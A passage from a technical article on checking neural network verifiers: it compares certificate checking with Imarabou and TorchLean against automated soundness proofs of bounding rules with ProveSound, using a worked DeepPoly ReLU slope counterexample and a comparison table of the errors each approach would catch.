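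Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on 90 properties of a network that steers a small robot. Both accepted every proof. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and Imarabou took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long, although Marabou had found each answer in under a second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures that make the program easier to prove but slower to run. At 106 seconds each, checking 6,000 certified images would take over a week, and proofs about image networks would probably be much larger.

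Large proofs may be unavoidable. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues point out that a method that always gave short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, and whether it does is a major open problem in computer science. But each leaf is quick to check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions.

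*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks Marabou's proofs by removing lemmas that the final contradiction doesn't need. *PICID* (2025) translates the proofs into Alethe, a format that other solvers also use. Its version of Marabou tests each set of multipliers before recording it. If a set fails, Marabou passes the case to an external solver, which either repairs the proof or shows that Marabou's answer was wrong.

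### The ReLU rule with a right and a wrong slope

Verifiers that propagate bounds reuse a few fixed rules, one for each type of layer. If every rule is sound and the code applies it correctly, the final bounds are sound for any network.

DeepPoly, a widely used method of this kind, bounds each neuron by linear formulas, as GPUPoly does. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. DeepPoly's upper bound is the straight line that equals 0 at x = l and u at x = u:

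ReLU(x) ≤ u × (x − l) / (u − l).

For x between 0 and u, the line exceeds x by −l × (u − x) / (u − l), which is never negative. For x below 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and the line is at or above 0. The rule is therefore sound for every such l and u.

Suppose a programmer uses a slope of ½ instead of u/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, the line reaches only 2 at x = 3, where ReLU(x) is 3. If the network's margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x), the faulty rule implies that the margin is at least 0.5, so the verifier issues a certificate. But the true margin at x = 3 is −0.5, so the certificate is false.

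The wrong slope still gives a valid bound when l is at least as far from zero as u. With l = −2 and u = 2, it gives the correct line. A tester who tried only such ranges would conclude that the rule works.

Any line c × x with a slope c between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound on ReLU(x). A slope of 1.2 gives 1.2 at x = 1, where ReLU(x) is 1, and a slope of −0.1 gives 0.1 at x = −1, where ReLU(x) is 0, so neither line is a lower bound. α-CROWN adjusts this slope by gradient descent to get tighter bounds, so its code must keep c between 0 and 1.

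### One small network in place of all networks

A person can check the ReLU rule by hand, but proofs for more complicated rules are long and need an expert. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) proposed a small language for writing such rules. A program in this language states which bounds each neuron has and how each type of layer computes new bounds from old ones. DeepPoly takes 20 lines in this language, while existing libraries run to thousands. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), by the same researchers, gave the language a precise meaning and introduced ProveSound, a program that tries to prove each rule automatically.

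For the ReLU rule, ProveSound sets up two neurons, one before the ReLU and one after it, whose values and bounds are unknowns instead of numbers. It assumes that the first neuron's bounds are correct, applies the rule, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the second neuron can lie outside its new bounds. With the slope of ½, Z3 could return l = −1, u = 3 and x = 3 as a counterexample. With the correct slope, no counterexample exists, which proves the rule.

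Some rules refer to additional neurons. DeepPoly, for instance, replaces a neuron in a formula with that neuron's bounds in terms of earlier neurons. ProveSound then adds those earlier neurons, again with unknown values and bounds. It assumes nothing about the rest of the network, so this small symbolic network represents every place in every network where the rule could apply. DeepPoly repeats the replacement until it reaches the input. The number of rounds varies between networks, so the programmer has to supply a loop invariant, as in Dafny.

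Singh and colleagues proved rules for seven published methods. The table gives the time in seconds that ProveSound took to prove some of these rules. A weighted sum covers both dense and convolutional layers. A dash means they did not prove a separate rule for that operation.

| Method | ReLU | Weighted sum | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranges (IBP) | 0.5 | 541 | 4.1 | 0.01 |
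| DeepPoly and CROWN | 1.5 | 890 | 197 | 0.4 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | 855 | 365 | 0.3 |
| RefineZono | 1.0 | 330 | 376 | 0.3 |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 | – | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Vegas (backward pass) | 0.6 | 25 | – | – |

The slowest of these proofs took 15 minutes, and none has to be repeated for new networks or images. Each proof holds for networks of any depth, but only up to a chosen layer width. For the weighted sums in the table, that width was 2,048 neurons, which is too small for a dense first layer on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 inputs. Singh and colleagues also ran the proofs for widths up to 8,192. They left out sigmoid and tanh because no known method can settle the resulting questions in every case.

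Automatic proofs are particularly useful when developers change a rule to make it faster. One implementation of DeepPoly reuses stored formulas from earlier layers, a shortcut that the original proof on paper doesn't cover. Singh and colleagues proved a version of this shortcut correct. They also proved the ReLU lower bound for all slopes from 0 to 1 at once, by treating the slope as another unknown.

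They inserted random errors into the rules of these methods to test whether ProveSound rejects faulty rules. ProveSound found the errors in the ReLU rules in under half a second and those in the pooling rules within 30 minutes. The errors were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often published rules are wrong.

ProveSound proves that the rules are sound as written in ConstraintFlow. Libraries such as auto_LiRPA are separate programs, and no proof shows that they follow these rules. The proof also doesn't show that the bounds are useful, since a rule that allowed every neuron to take any value would pass.

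### Rules and certificates in Lean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) combines bounding rules with the checking of individual answers in the proof assistant Lean. It describes a network once, as a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning, and uses the same graph to run the network, bound it and check certificates. It includes soundness proofs for propagating plain ranges through this graph.

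For tighter bounds, an outside program such as α,β-CROWN can do the search on a graphics processor and write out its ranges, linear formulas and slopes as a certificate. TorchLean then recomputes each step and accepts the certificate only if the results match. The outside program isn't part of the trusted base, because a bug in it should make the check fail.

The results so far are small. George and colleagues certified 318 of 360 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, using a linear classifier of 8 × 8-pixel handwritten digits. The classifier labelled 349 of the images correctly. Checking took 0.03 milliseconds per image. On 30 problems with MNIST networks in the style of the yearly competition, TorchLean's own methods proved six. α-CROWN proved 13 on a graphics processor, but these count as checked only after TorchLean checks their certificates, and George and colleagues list them separately.

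TorchLean partly covers rounding. Lean's logic can't reason about its built-in floating-point numbers, so George and colleagues wrote their own bit-by-bit model of float32. They proved that its basic operations round correctly when no result overflows, and that interval arithmetic built on the model is sound. No proof connects the model to a real graphics processor, which may add numbers in a different order. One step in training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with the model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. For the MNIST problems, TorchLean used Lean's fast built-in numbers instead, so the arithmetic behind those six results belongs to the trusted base.

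Work in other proof assistants covers different parts of the problem. George and colleagues mention Brucker and Stell's tools for importing networks into Isabelle and proving properties of them. Murray's Rocq proofs do cover float32 rounding in the network, but they concern Lipschitz bounds, not bound propagation.

Certificates are also becoming available for branch and bound. LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates* describes a command that checks certificates from an α,β-CROWN search against TorchLean's definition of the network. To confirm a complete answer, a checker must also show that the subproblems together cover the whole ball. The verifier NY writes its multipliers as exact fractions for an external checker called Clean. NY's competition results have no certificates because it turns them off in competition mode to solve more problems.

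### Which errors each approach would catch

The errors from earlier sections show how the two approaches differ.

| Error | Does checking each answer catch it? | Does proving the rules catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong slope in a bounding rule | Yes, when a proof depends on it | Yes, before anyone uses the rule |
| Code that misreads a pooling layer | Only if the checker reads the network file itself | No |
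| Lost subproblem | Yes | No |
| Wrong answer from a solver | Yes, if the verifier can produce a proof | No |
| Rounding in the verifier | Yes, if the checker's arithmetic is exact | No |
| Rounding in the network | Only if the proof accounts for it | No, because the proofs use real arithmetic |

Proving the bounding rules would not have caught the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, because the rule for average pooling was correct but the code applied it to the wrong pixels. Checking each answer might have missed the bug too. If the verifier gives the checker equations with the pooling windows in the wrong place, the multipliers can be a correct proof about a different network.

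Imarabou is vulnerable to this kind of error because it receives the network as a list of equations, and no proof shows that those equations match the original file. As with the Dafny certifier's weight file, an engineer can check for a mismatch by evaluating the equations on a few real images and comparing the results with the network's outputs.

Checking each answer is much better than SoundnessBench at finding lost subproblems, because a proof checker would detect even one missing branch in any tree it checks.

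For solver errors, the benefit of checking proofs depends on which networks the proofs cover. Marabou's false answers on SoundnessBench all concerned tanh networks and transformers. The proof method by Isac and colleagues handles only functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, so Marabou could not have produced proofs for those answers. A user who accepted only answers with proofs would have rejected them all, along with every true answer on those networks. ProveSound does not protect against solver errors, because it treats the answer as correct whenever a rule calls an external solver.

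Neither Imarabou nor ProveSound accounts for rounding in the deployed network. This omission can be serious for bound propagation, as it was when GPUPoly's VRA fell in Murray's float32 comparison. A proof of DeepPoly's rules in real arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.
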